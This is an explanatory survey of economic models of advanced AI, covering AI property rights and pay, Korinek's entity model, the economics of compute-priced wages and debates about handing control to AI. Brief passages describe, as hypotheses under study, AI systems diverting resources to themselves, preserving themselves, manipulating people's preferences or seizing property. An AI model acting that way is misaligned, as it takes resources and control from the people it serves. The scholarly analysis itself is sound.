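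*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a largely sympathetic response, criticises the first version of the game for having only a united humanity and a single AI system, each with two possible moves. In reality, one company could break the peace for everyone. Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could copy its members or multiply its abilities within months, as AI systems might.

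Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that people have. They think people would be less safe if AI systems had rights to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. They would also impose duties on AI systems that own property, such as reporting how they use their computing power. An AI system with savings could pay a fine, so the law would then have a way to deter it.

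### Whether pay makes AI workers more productive

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, by the same two authors, argues that AI workers with goals of their own will work better if they can keep some of what they earn and spend it on those goals. Unpaid ones will do as little as they can and have no reason to invent anything. Their owners will also keep them from the most valuable jobs, for example by refusing to let a good AI researcher work for a competitor. And because unpaid AI workers see no wages, they can't tell which work is worth most.

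Their evidence is about human workers. They cite Markevich and Zhuravskaya's estimate that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by between 39 and 86 percent and total output by nearly 18 percent. They also cite Kornai's finding that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. The serfdom estimate is more relevant because East German workers were paid wages, and central planning could explain much of the productivity gap.

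Whether either finding applies to AI depends on how well developers can shape what an AI system wants. Landowners could not make serfs enjoy their work, but a developer can train a system to do a task well and test whether it does. Pay adds nothing if training works, but it might help if training fails in ways that are hard to detect, because the system could then hold back effort unnoticed. The Windfall Trust essay argues that monitoring and punishing AI systems would be harder and more expensive than it is with people.

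If pay did raise output, owners would have a reason to offer it without any change in the law. Suppose an AI system produces $100,000 a year unpaid and would produce $130,000 if it could keep $20,000. Its owner would gain $10,000 by paying. But the owner could take the $20,000 back afterwards, and a system that expected this would not make the extra effort. A law that protected the payment could therefore benefit both the owner and the system, without having to free the system completely.

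The essay does propose an arrangement short of complete freedom, in which companies might receive a share of their systems' earnings to preserve their incentive to develop AI. Competition could make that share very large. If developers can create new AI workers cheaply, they will prefer systems that work well for little pay, and wages will fall towards the cost of running the machine, as in Hanson's model. AI workers would then keep much of their earnings only if they were hard to copy or if paying them more made them more productive.

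### Whether self-owned AIs would end up owning everything

The main objection to these proposals is that AI systems with property rights might soon own nearly everything. They could work day and night, spend money only on electricity and reinvest the rest of their income. New ones could enter the market as fast as factories could make chips, whereas a human worker takes about twenty years to raise. Their wealth would grow at a rate that depends on how much they earn and save.

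Salib and Goldstein reply that even after AI systems become better than people at every task, they may keep buying things from people if their own time or computing power is worth more elsewhere. They also note that work that still needs people can take up a larger share of the economy, as with Jones and Tonetti's weak links. Manufacturing and farming, for example, shrank as a share of output in the twentieth century because they became so much more efficient. Neither point guarantees that people would keep much of their property, and Salib and Goldstein don't claim that it does.

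The Windfall Trust essay relies more on growth. If AI systems consume half of everything but the economy grows faster because they are free, it will eventually be more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been, and people will then consume more than if they had kept everything. If freedom raises growth from 5 to 6 percent a year, the economy will take 73 years to become twice as large as it would have been. If it raises growth from 10 to 15 percent, this will take 16 years.

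The calculation also assumes that the AI systems' share stops at half. If people's share shrank by 2 percent every year while freedom added only 1 percentage point to growth, people would fall further each year below what they would have had if they owned the AI. Their consumption could still rise, since the economy would be growing by 6 percent.

The essay proposes keeping wealth from concentrating by taxing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems own them, and redistributing the money. Salib and Goldstein are less worried that governments would tax AI systems too heavily, because extreme taxes would destroy the gains from trading with them. They point out that foreign companies mostly keep their property even though they cannot vote. But a tax heavy enough to stop AI systems from acquiring most wealth would also take away much of the pay that is supposed to make them work harder and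 keep the peace.

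## AI agents as independent claimants on resources

Unlike the models of paid AI workers, Korinek's framework initially sets aside legal rights and looks at what people and machines each use up, what they contribute and how fast they multiply. Korinek introduced it by imagining an observer from another galaxy who sees people carrying little black boxes and constantly checking them. The observer can't easily tell which controls the other, and would probably describe the people and the boxes as two moderately intelligent kinds of thing that depend on each other.

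### People and machines as entities

Korinek calls both people and machines "entities" and gives them the same four properties:

- An entity absorbs resources to maintain itself, improve itself or multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, but the economic function is the same.
- It supplies an input to production, such as human labour or machine labour.
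- It behaves as if it had preferences.
- Its numbers change over time according to a law of motion.

The law of motion is a multiplication:

next year's number = G(x) × this year's number

Here x is what each entity absorbs in a year, and G is a growth function. Suppose a tenth of all robots wear out every year. If the robots absorb just enough to replace that tenth, G equals 1 and their number stays the same. Korinek calls this amount the subsistence level. Their number grows if they absorb more and shrinks if they absorb less.

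The third property does not require a machine to be conscious. An economist can describe the same behaviour as maximising satisfaction or as maximising growth, and a computer virus already absorbs resources without wanting anything. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, added Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources whatever its final goal, because these things help with almost any goal.

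Machines are only one example of the entities Korinek considers. Horses lived in symbiosis with people for centuries, until tractors made them useless on farms. Corporations absorb resources and accumulate wealth while their shareholders have limited control over them. Korinek also includes people who might one day pay for biological enhancements and become far more capable than everyone else. The standard growth model is a special case in which the only entities are people and ordinary capital.

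### How many people and machines an economy can support

In the general model, output depends on three inputs:

output = F(A_h × L_h, A_m × L_m, T)

L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m measure how productive each is. T is a fixed factor, such as land or energy, that nobody can produce more of. Markets clear when people and machines together absorb everything the economy produces:

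human absorption + machine absorption = output

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, used these equations to find how many people and machines an economy can support indefinitely. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued that a population grows until its members have only enough to survive. Korinek's frontier consists of the steady combinations of human and machine populations in which neither could be larger without the other being smaller.

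In his simplest example, people and machines do the same work. If land earns half of all income, the production function becomes:

output = √(land × (people + A × machines))

A is the number of people whose work one machine can do. Suppose there are 100 units of land, and each person and each machine needs 1 unit of output a year to subsist. Without machines, the land supports exactly 100 people, who produce 100 units of output a year.

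A machine that does the work of one person competes with people for resources. Because the amount of land is fixed, adding one such machine to an economy of 100 people raises output by only about half a unit, but the machine needs a whole unit. With 50 machines, the economy could support only 50 people.

Machines start to benefit people when they produce more than they use. In this example, a machine has to do the work of more than two people. Korinek's general condition is:

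(1 − α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

Here α is land's share of income, and s_m and s_h are the subsistence levels of machines and people. Machines can therefore pass the threshold either by working better or by needing less. A larger land share raises the threshold.

The table shows what happens when each machine does the work of six people.

| Machines | People | Output | Total human wages | Share of land that people own |
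|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| 120 | 180 | 300 | 30 | 100% |
| 400 | 100 | 500 | 10 | 36% |
| 600 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0% |

The first 120 machines raise the number of people from 100 to 180, because each machine produces more than the one unit it needs. After that, each extra machine produces less than it needs and can survive only with income from land, which leaves less for people. The frontier runs from the second row to the last. The first row lies inside it because the second has more people and more machines.

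In the second row, wages cover only a sixth of what people need, and they live mainly on income from land they own. Korinek gives two interpretations. People may own everything, including the machines, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke", because their wages only just pay for their upkeep. The result for people is the same in both cases and depends on who owns the land.

Korinek measures how well people do by how many of them the economy can support. That was reasonable for Malthus's time but is less so for rich countries, where higher incomes have not led to larger families. If the population in the example were instead fixed at 100 and those people owned everything, they would do best with about 133 machines, and each person would have 1.67 units a year instead of 1.

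### An economy without people

In the last row of the table, 600 machines produce 600 units and use all of them. Korinek concludes that an economy can function without people, and he considers it a fallacy that an economy needs human customers. Demand comes from whoever has income to spend, and machines could spend theirs on electricity, repairs and more machines.

The example assumes that machines can do everything people do, which makes this look easier than it would be. AI systems today depend on people to build power stations, make chips and replace failed parts. If even one essential task of this kind required people, the number of machines would fall to zero along with the number of people.

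### How machines could gain a larger share

People would prefer the economy described in the second row of the table, so something has to cause a shift away from it. Korinek distinguishes between market and non-market ways this could happen.

In the market, AI systems might start with some property of their own. They might also accumulate it because they are more productive than people, or because they are more patient and so save more.

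Outside the market, more intelligent systems could extract people's resources or take them by force. A milder version is what economists call "agency rent", the extra income that managers obtain because owners can't fully monitor them. A sufficiently intelligent machine might likewise divert more resources to itself than its upkeep requires, even if a person nominally owned it.

In the third row of the table, the machines absorb 160 units of land income in addition to their wages. The table's figures would be the same whether the machines owned 64 percent of the land or people owned all of it and the machines diverted 64 percent of the rent. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, accordingly separates property rights from the question of who in fact determines how resources are used.

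### What happens as machines keep improving

Korinek also considered what would happen if machines became more productive without limit. In this case, he finds that the number of people and the value of an extra worker both fall towards zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

- AI systems have no property, so the economy stays at the point that is best for people.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed resources needed to make what people consume.
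- AI systems depend on at least one good that cannot be made without human labour.

The second condition seems unlikely to hold on Earth, since data centres and farms both need land and energy. The third might hold for a while, but developers would have a strong incentive to automate that work.

The first condition is stricter than the example requires. Suppose people own a tenth of the land and never sell it. When a machine does the work of six people, the economy supports about 31 people. If machines become ten times as productive, it supports about 288, because rents rise with output. Korinek's result therefore seems to depend on AI systems, once they can own property, continuing to acquire land until people have almost none. Whether they would depends on how much people and AI systems save and whether people are willing to sell.

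### Signs of machine absorption in the US economy

Korinek tried to measure how much economic output machines already absorb. Using US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018, he counted consumption (68 percent of output) as human absorption, investment (18 percent) as machine absorption, and government spending (17 percent) as shared. The total exceeds 100 percent because the United States imported more than it exported.

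He considered the machine figure much too low, because most of what AI systems use appears in business accounts as a production cost. But investment also includes new homes, which people live in, so in that respect the figure is too high.

Korinek also argued that the growth rate depends on whose purchases economists use to measure it. Suppose people and machines both have 2 percent more to spend than the year before. If the price of computing has fallen by 20 percent and the price of what people buy has risen by 2 percent, machines can buy 27.5 percent more, while people can buy no more than before. The Darden School of Business reported Korinek's estimate that the machine economy grew at double-digit rates over about a decade while the human economy almost stagnated.

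These figures are weak evidence that machines have become claimants in their own right. The accounts look the same whether a company builds a server farm to earn profits for its shareholders or because its algorithms have taken control of the budget. Korinek says only that such trends are consistent with the rise of AI agents, and the owned-capital models explain them equally well.

### The missing AI consumers

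In February 2026, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that most economists who model highly advanced AI leave out the possibility that AI systems consume. He thinks that if AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, their spending on those goals should probably count as consumption. He named Trammell and Patel's essay as an example of this omission and Korinek as the main exception.

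Kulveit considers the mathematics usually correct, but he objects that a model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and that the choice of what to keep largely determines the answer. He wants economists to say whether the AI systems in their models are agents, whether those systems own capital, how the model treats their consumption and what system of government it assumes. He has similar doubts about models that ignore how easily AI systems can copy themselves, or that assume property is secure.

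Another weak point is that economists normally take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people living among much more capable AI systems to five-year-olds, whose parents can change what they want by pointing out consequences, offering new experiences or manipulating them. If AI systems could do the same to adults, satisfying people's preferences would be a poor measure of how well an economy served them.

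To show how quickly hidden assumptions increase the chance of error, Kulveit imagines an analysis that relies on ten of them, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. All ten would be right only 0.6 percent of the time. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but many are probably correlated. If people kept firm control of AI systems, for instance, the systems would be less likely either to own capital or to manipulate people. If all ten assumptions depended on a single question, the chance that all were right would be 60 percent.

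One reader replied that predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share do not seem to depend on whether some AI systems are consumers. This is largely right. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest equation, a given number of machines produces the same output whoever owns them. Ownership affects growth only through how much the owners reinvest, and AI systems that own machines might well reinvest more than people do. But people would no longer do all the consuming if AI systems kept part of the income and spent it on their own goals.

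The same reader thought economists need only state their assumptions that AI systems do what people want and that law and markets survive. Kulveit answered that a debate about distribution also has to specify which people, or which purposes, the systems serve.

He gave the example of a wealthy philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science. AI systems govern it because the founder trusts them more than people to protect its mission. The foundation keeps the intellectual property it creates and reinvests what it earns. The founder might later have second thoughts, but by then nobody can change the arrangement. The AI systems are doing what the founder asked, but no living person receives the income or decides how to use it.

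In Korinek's terms, the foundation is an entity that absorbs resources to grow. It starts with a gift and gets further resources through the market, so AI systems can become independent claimants without rebelling or breaking any law. People might still benefit from its discoveries, but only on the foundation's terms. The law would still require a human director or a legal trustee, but if they always deferred to the AI systems, the foundation would work much as Kulveit describes.

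Another reader objected that when an AI system buys something that makes it more productive, the purchase is investment, not consumption. The reader also expected AI agents to consume far less than people, since that is what makes them cheap to employ, and doubted that their total consumption would exceed people's even if they outnumbered people a thousand to one. An AI system that used up vast amounts for its own sake, for example by collecting paperclips, would be a sign that its developers had failed to align it with human goals.

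In accounting terms, a foundation that reinvests everything consumes nothing, but the land and electricity it uses are still unavailable to everyone else. Ordinary investment eventually allows some person to consume more, whereas the foundation's investment may only ever fund further investment. Korinek's concept of absorption avoids the dispute over whether to call this use of resources consumption or investment.

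The claim about total consumption is less certain. If AI agents outnumbered people a thousand to one and the average person consumed $40,000 a year, the agents would consume more than people in total once each spent over $40 a year on its own goals. Whether they would spend anything this way depends on the goals developers train them to have.

Reviewers' preferences may help explain why so few economists have taken up these questions. An economist who largely agreed with Kulveit said that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

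### Amodei's economy of AI systems

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay by the head of an AI company on how powerful AI could benefit the world, briefly describes a capitalist economy of AI systems as one possible future. These systems would give resources to people according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement that could ultimately derive from human values.

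People in such an economy might be very well off, but their income would depend on the AI systems' judgement, whereas in the owned-capital models they are entitled to it as owners. If the AI systems stopped supporting someone, that person would have no shares to sell, unless the arrangement also gave people property.

The passage attracted new attention on November 16, 2026, when the venture capitalist Bill Gurley pointed to it in a post about "handoverism", the view that humanity should or will hand control of the world to AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, treated it as the most concrete version of that view and argued that the central economic question is who owns the AI agents. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited the passage as one of Amodei's statements in favour of leaving decisions to AI. Mills also noted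 that Amodei had said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing over government to AI but thinks automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is clearly desirable in many cases. He did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

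*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI consistent with his other public statements. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argued that such support is a reasonable inference from his writing. The passage alone is weak evidence for that inference, because it describes a possible economy without recommending it. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks also doesn't settle the economic question the passage raises, since AI systems could own most property and decide what to give people without holding public office.

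## One economy worked out under the three views

Published models of advanced AI differ in both their technology and who owns the AI, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of ownership. The following example keeps the technology fixed and changes only who owns what. Its round numbers are invented for illustration and are not a forecast.

The economy starts with 100 units of capital, such as data centres, robots and factories. Each unit yields 0.20 units of output a year after repairs and replacements. AI workers run on this capital and do all the work, so human wages are zero. Half the output goes to the AI workers as pay and half to whoever owns the capital. People and AI systems each spend 4 percent of their wealth a year and invest the rest of their income in new capital.

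These assumptions are common in this kind of model. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also make output proportional to capital once labour no longer matters, so doubling the machines doubles output. They describe an AI entity that owns all capital and spends a fixed fraction of its resources on its own goals. In one footnote, they use a 20 percent net yield on capital and assume that people value consumption 4 percent less for each year they have to wait. That yield is well above what capital earns today, so everything in the example happens fast.

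The three views then differ as follows:

- Under owned capital, people own all 100 units and the AI workers too, so they collect both halves of the output.
- If AI systems are paid workers, people own all the capital at the start, but the AI workers keep their pay and can buy capital with it.
- If AI systems are independent claimants, they keep their pay and also own half the capital at the start.

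### How the shares change

Suppose AI workers keep their pay but start with no wealth. In the first year, the economy produces 20 units. The AI workers earn 10 and, because they have no wealth yet, spend nothing. People also earn 10, spend 4 and save 6. At the end of the year, people own 106 units of capital and AI workers own 10.

In the second year, the 116 units of capital produce 23.2 units of output. The AI workers earn half of that, 11.6, plus a return of 1 on the capital they now own, and they spend 0.4. They end the year with 22.2 units, and people have 112.4. People's share of wealth has fallen from 100 to 84 percent in two years, although they have become richer.

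Over longer periods, it is easier to let growth compound continuously. All capital together grows at the rate at which it yields output, minus what its owners spend:

growth of total wealth = 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16

People receive only half of what their capital produces, so their wealth grows more slowly:

growth of human wealth = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06

After t years, total wealth is 100 × e^(0.16t) and human wealth is 100 × e^(0.06t), where e is about 2.718. Dividing the second by the first gives the human wealth share:

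human wealth share = e^(−0.10t)

People's share falls to half after 7 years and to a tenth after 23. If AI systems also start with half the capital, people's share is half as large at every point and reaches a tenth after 16 years. If people own everything, their wealth grows by 16 percent a year and their share stays at 100 percent.

| | Human wealth at the start | Growth of human wealth | Human wealth after 23 years | Human wealth share after 23 years |
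|---|---|---|---|---|
| People own everything | 100 | 16% a year | 3,981 | 100% |
| AI workers keep their pay | 100 | 6% a year | 398 | 10% |
| AI systems also start with half the capital | 50 | 6% a year | 199 | 5% |

Total wealth after 23 years is 3,981 in every row. People grow richer in every row, and even in the last two their wealth and consumption roughly quadruple. But they have ten times as much wealth in the first row as in the second, and so ten times the share of the total.

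Everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth, so the human share of consumption equals the human share of wealth, provided that AI systems' spending on their own goals counts as consumption. People's consumption is a much smaller share of output because the economy reinvests most of what it produces. It is 20 percent of output if people own everything, and 2 percent in year 23 if AI workers keep their pay.

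### Why the share keeps falling

People's share keeps falling because of the AI workers' pay, not because of the capital they may start with. If AI systems owned half the capital but every owner collected all the output of its own capital, human wealth would grow by 16 percent a year and people would keep half of all wealth forever.

Trammell and Patel give four conditions under which inequality between people would stop growing after full automation: everyone faces the same tax rate, saves at the same rate and earns the same return, and nobody suffers a shock to their wealth. People and AI systems would meet all four in this variant. But once AI workers also earn pay, they have an income that people lack, so equal returns on capital no longer keep the shares constant.

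Whether AI workers save or spend their pay changes people's share of the economy, but not how rich people are. If the AI workers spent all their pay each year, they would never own any capital, and after 23 years the economy would be a tenth of the size. People would then own 100 percent of wealth instead of 10 percent, but they would still have 398 units. They would also consume the same amount, which would be 29 percent of total consumption instead of 10 percent.

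It also makes no difference to people whether their AI workers keep the pay or foreign companies collect it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses the same equations for a country that depends on foreign AI and for an economy partly controlled by autonomous AI. It describes a "dual human–TAI economy" (TAI is transformative AI), in which people and AI systems both accumulate capital. The human share gradually vanishes even though the AI systems respect people's property.

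They also expect the AI systems to capture all the benefits of faster growth, whereas people in the example get some of them. The results differ because people in the dual economy run their own capital, perhaps with AI as a tool, so their part of the economy stagnates. In the example, AI workers run people's capital, and people earn a 10 percent return on it.

Another result in the same paper suggests that AI workers' share of output in the example is too high. Growiec and colleagues expect physical capital to become the bottleneck, because chips and robots are harder to copy than software. The income share of AI services would then fall towards zero, and the share of physical capital would rise towards 100 percent. If AI workers earned 10 percent of output instead of 50, the human wealth share would take 115 years to fall to a tenth. If they began with 50 percent and this fraction shrank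 by 10 percent a year, the human wealth share would never fall below 37 percent.

### How much more AI workers would have to produce

So far in this example, AI workers produce the same amount whether or not they keep their pay. If they worked better for pay, as Salib and Goldstein argue, people might gain by giving up half the output.

For that, human wealth would have to grow by at least 16 percent a year, as it does when people own everything:

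half the yield − 0.04 = 0.16

The yield would therefore have to be 0.40, so paying AI workers would have to double the output of each unit of capital. The economy would then grow by 36 percent a year. After 23 years, people would again have 3,981 units, but this would be only 1 percent of all wealth. If they had also given up half the capital at the start, a yield of 0.40 would leave them with half as much as under full ownership. With a yield of 0.44, they would catch up after 35 years.

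The Windfall Trust essay's condition, that the economy doubles, is easier to meet because the AI systems' share there stops at half. In the example, their share keeps growing because they reinvest. If pay raised the yield by half, to 0.30, output after 3 years would be more than twice as high as without pay, which meets the essay's condition. But human wealth would grow by only 11 percent a year. After 23 years, people would have 1,259 units instead of 3,981, and the gap would widen every year.

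Smaller payments need a smaller increase in output. If AI workers keep a fraction φ of output, people break even when:

new yield = 0.20 ÷ (1 − φ)

If AI workers keep 10 percent of output, the yield has to rise by 11 percent, and if they keep 25 percent, it has to rise by 33 percent. The essay attributes an increase of nearly 18 percent in Russia's total output to the end of serfdom. An increase of that size would justify letting AI workers keep about 15 percent. If they kept half, an 18 percent increase would leave people with 603 units after 23 years, compared with 398 if pay had no effect on output and 3,981 if people owned everything.

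There is little evidence so far that AI systems work better for pay. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, some asked the model to behave like a human participant, and some did both. None of these prompts had a significant effect. The models had room to improve, since without any offer they solved only 25 percent of the Sudokus on average. But a length limit on their answers, including their reasoning, restricted how much extra effort they could make.

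Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* that neither tips nor threats reliably improved models' results on difficult academic tests. Performance on some individual questions changed a lot, but there was no way to predict which ones.

Both studies tested the effect of promises. The models in the Belotti experiment received no money, and a model that cannot own or spend anything has no obvious reason to care about an offer. Developers also train models to answer as well as they can without pay. The results therefore count against the idea that merely mentioning money helps, but they provide little evidence about AI systems that have their own goals and savings to spend on them.

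### What the result depends on

Besides the fixed division of output between AI workers and owners, four assumptions carry the result:

- People and AI systems spend the same fraction of their wealth. If people spent 10 percent a year instead of 4 while AI workers kept their pay, human wealth would stay at 100 forever and the human share would fall faster. AI workers might also spend more than 4 percent early on if they expected to earn much more later.
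- The economy can always produce more of every good. If land or energy were scarce, extra capital would yield less and less, and what people need could become expensive. Having 398 units of wealth would then not guarantee that people could buy more food than they could with 100. Growiec and colleagues warn that human and AI economies on a finite planet might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals.
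- Property is secure. People in the second row of the table own a tenth of all capital after 23 years and still collect the full return on it. If AI systems could seize that capital, the growth rates would no longer tell us anything about what people have.
- People earn no wages. The figures are totals for all people, so anyone who starts without capital has nothing in any of the three cases unless others share with them. Wages would help those people most, but they would have to grow with the economy to change the human share much. If people earned 2 units a year on top of the output in the example and saved all of it, they would have 497 units after 23 years instead of 398, and their share would be 11 percent instead of 10.

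## Whether AI agents would hire people or buy from them

The example in the previous section set human wages to zero, but AI agents might have a reason to hire people, or to buy what they make, even after AI becomes better at every job. The best-known argument for this comes from David Ricardo's nineteenth-century theory of trade between countries. Most of the dispute is about how much the work would pay.

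### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI agent with a kitchen robot sells both code and meals, and a person can produce both too:

| | Pages of code per hour | Meals per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI agent is better at both cooking and writing code. But in the time it takes to cook a meal, it could write 5 pages of code, whereas the person could write only half a page in the time they take. Economists say that the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. If the two trade at 2 pages per meal, the person can cook for an hour and get 4 pages instead of writing 1. The AI agent gets 2 meals for 4 pages instead of giving up 10 pages to cook them itself. Any wage between 1 and 10 pages an hour leaves both better off.

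Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies comparative advantage to radiology. It argues that an AI system should leave judgements about a patient's situation to a radiologist, because the computing power it would use to judge one case could instead diagnose thousands of other scans. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that comparative advantage will preserve good jobs if something, such as a shortage of computing power, limits the amount of AI but not the number of people.

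*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle of comparative advantage does not guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

### What copying changes

An AI agent can cook and code at the same time by running a second copy of itself, so it doesn't have to give up an hour of coding to cook for an hour. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, argues that cooking for itself instead of hiring a person then costs the agent only as much as starting that copy.

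Suppose an hour of AI work costs $2 in computing power, ignoring the robot and the ingredients. The AI agent can cook 2 meals, an hour's work for a person, in 6 minutes for 20 cents, so nobody would pay a person more than 20 cents an hour to cook. Comparative advantage still holds, and the AI agent would trade up to 10 pages of code for an hour of the person's work. But competition between copies of the agent has pushed the price of an hour's output, 100 pages, down to $2, so 10 pages are worth only 20 cents.

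Kulveit thinks comparative advantage is consistent with a wage of one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage if future AI replaces most work as cheaply as current AI replaces dull copywriting. In the United States, that would be less than a tenth of a cent an hour. At that wage, small frictions could make a person not worth hiring. People would be slow compared with machines and could not follow AI systems that exchange internal representations directly.

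### The price of an hour of computing

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, turns this cap into a formula for tasks on which AI can fully replace people:

highest wage = λ × k × r

Here r is the hourly rent of a chip, k is the number of chip-hours needed for an hour of AI work, and λ is the number of AI hours that replace one human hour. If an hour of human work costs more than λkr, firms use only AI. If it costs less, they hire only people. The number of people looking for work does not appear in the formula, because the market for computing power sets the cap on wages.

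Zhu assumes, based on prices from 2024 and 2025, that an H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for $2 an hour. If one chip does the work of one person, the wage cap is also $2 an hour. The cap falls to 10 cents if a small model that needs a twentieth of a chip is good enough, and rises to $10 if the rent is $5 and a person does the work of two AI agents.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Zhu bases the range for λ on studies in which people saved 14 to 40 percent of their time by working with AI assistants. Those studies don't measure how many hours of AI work it takes to replace a person. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...* offers more direct evidence, based on tasks the evaluator METR uses to measure the length of job AI can complete. That length still doubled about every three months when the analysis counted only attempts that cost at most 1/32 of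 what a person would charge. For a worker who charges $60 an hour, that is less than $2 for a one-hour task. But the tasks are mostly software work, and the measure requires AI to succeed only half the time.

The cap may also apply to some tasks long before others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay will fall towards the cost of computing for tasks whose results machines can measure. Wages for other tasks would rise with productivity until someone finds a way to measure their results too.

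A rent of $2 also reflects a time when AI can replace only some workers. If one chip could replace anyone who earns $50 an hour, firms would bid up the rent until it approached $50 or manufacturers had built enough chips. If a chip and its share of a data centre cost $40,000, lasted 40,000 hours and used 10 cents of electricity an hour, the rent would eventually settle at about $1.10, leaving aside interest. How quickly the cap falls from $50 towards $1.10 depends on how fast the industry can build chips and data centres.

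### Restrepo's economy with abundant computing power

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines where wages end up once computing power (compute) is plentiful. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, which AI does by controlling machines, as well as therapy and medical care, where he thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.

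The model distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so output can't keep growing unless there is more and more of it or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics and national security. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that the arts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics might be supplementary.

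He concludes that AI will eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If only people did an essential task, everything else would grow while that task did not, so shifting some compute to it would raise output. People might still work alongside AI on these tasks, and some supplementary work might remain entirely human.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens to wages. An economy has 100 people and two essential tasks, and its output is the square root of the product of the amounts done of each task. Each person can do one unit of either task a year. AI needs 1 unit of compute to replace a person at the first task and 4 units at the second.

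| Compute | Output if only people can do the second task | Wage | Output if AI can do both | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 900 | 300 | 1.5 | 325 | 1 | 31% |
| 9,000 | 949 | 4.7 | 2,350 | 1 | 4% |

As long as only people can do the second task, more compute makes them scarcer and raises their wages. Once AI can do both tasks and there are more than 400 units of compute, people and compute simply add up:

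output = 0.25 × (compute + 4 × people)

A person who does the second task frees 4 units of compute for other uses, and each unit produces 0.25 units of output, so the wage is 1. The wage stays at 1 however much compute there is, so the labour share falls towards zero as compute grows. Restrepo shows that output becomes additive in this way whatever formula originally combined the tasks, provided that doubling all work doubles output. Supplementary work doesn't stop the labour share from falling, because people who do it earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them. If they earned more, firms would automate the work.

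The wage's path to this point depends on whether the software or the compute comes first. If AI can already do both tasks while compute is scarce, the wage in the example rises smoothly from 0.5 to 1. If compute accumulates before AI can do the second task, the wage climbs well above 1, then drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do it.

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce output worth their old wages. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in a competitive market that already uses everyone efficiently.

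This is a reason to expect that average wages could exceed today's, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The guarantee is relative to Restrepo's starting point, an economy in which computers do no work at all, like the first row of the table. After AI learns both tasks, workers in the second row are still twice as well off as in the first, but they earn a third less than the 1.5 they earned just before.

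### How scarce compute would be

Restrepo and Kulveit agree that the cost of compute limits wages, but differ on how scarce compute is. Restrepo treats it as the input that limits the whole economy, so human work that saves compute is valuable. In Kulveit's account, running another copy of an AI costs so little that saving the need for one is worth almost nothing.

Restrepo's figures suggest that computing power would be very scarce at first. He puts the world's computers at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18, so all the computers together would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The 10^21 is a 2023 estimate and is now too low, but even 100 times as much would match at most 10 million brains. Zhu's assumption that one chip can replace a worker implies much less scarcity, since an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Restrepo also cites 10^54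 operations a second as possible in the very long run, which would make the computing power of all human brains negligible by comparison.

Cheap compute lowers prices as well as wages, so it would not by itself make people poor. In the cooking example, a person earned 20 cents an hour and the AI agent's meals cost 10 cents each. An hour's pay bought 2 meals, as many as the person could cook in that time. It could instead buy 10 pages of code, while the person could write only 1. If compute became ten times cheaper, the wage would fall to 2 cents and a meal to 1 cent, so an hour's pay would still buy 2 meals. Similarly, if AI needed 10,000 times less compute for both tasks in Restrepo's economy, the wage would still be 1 unit of output.

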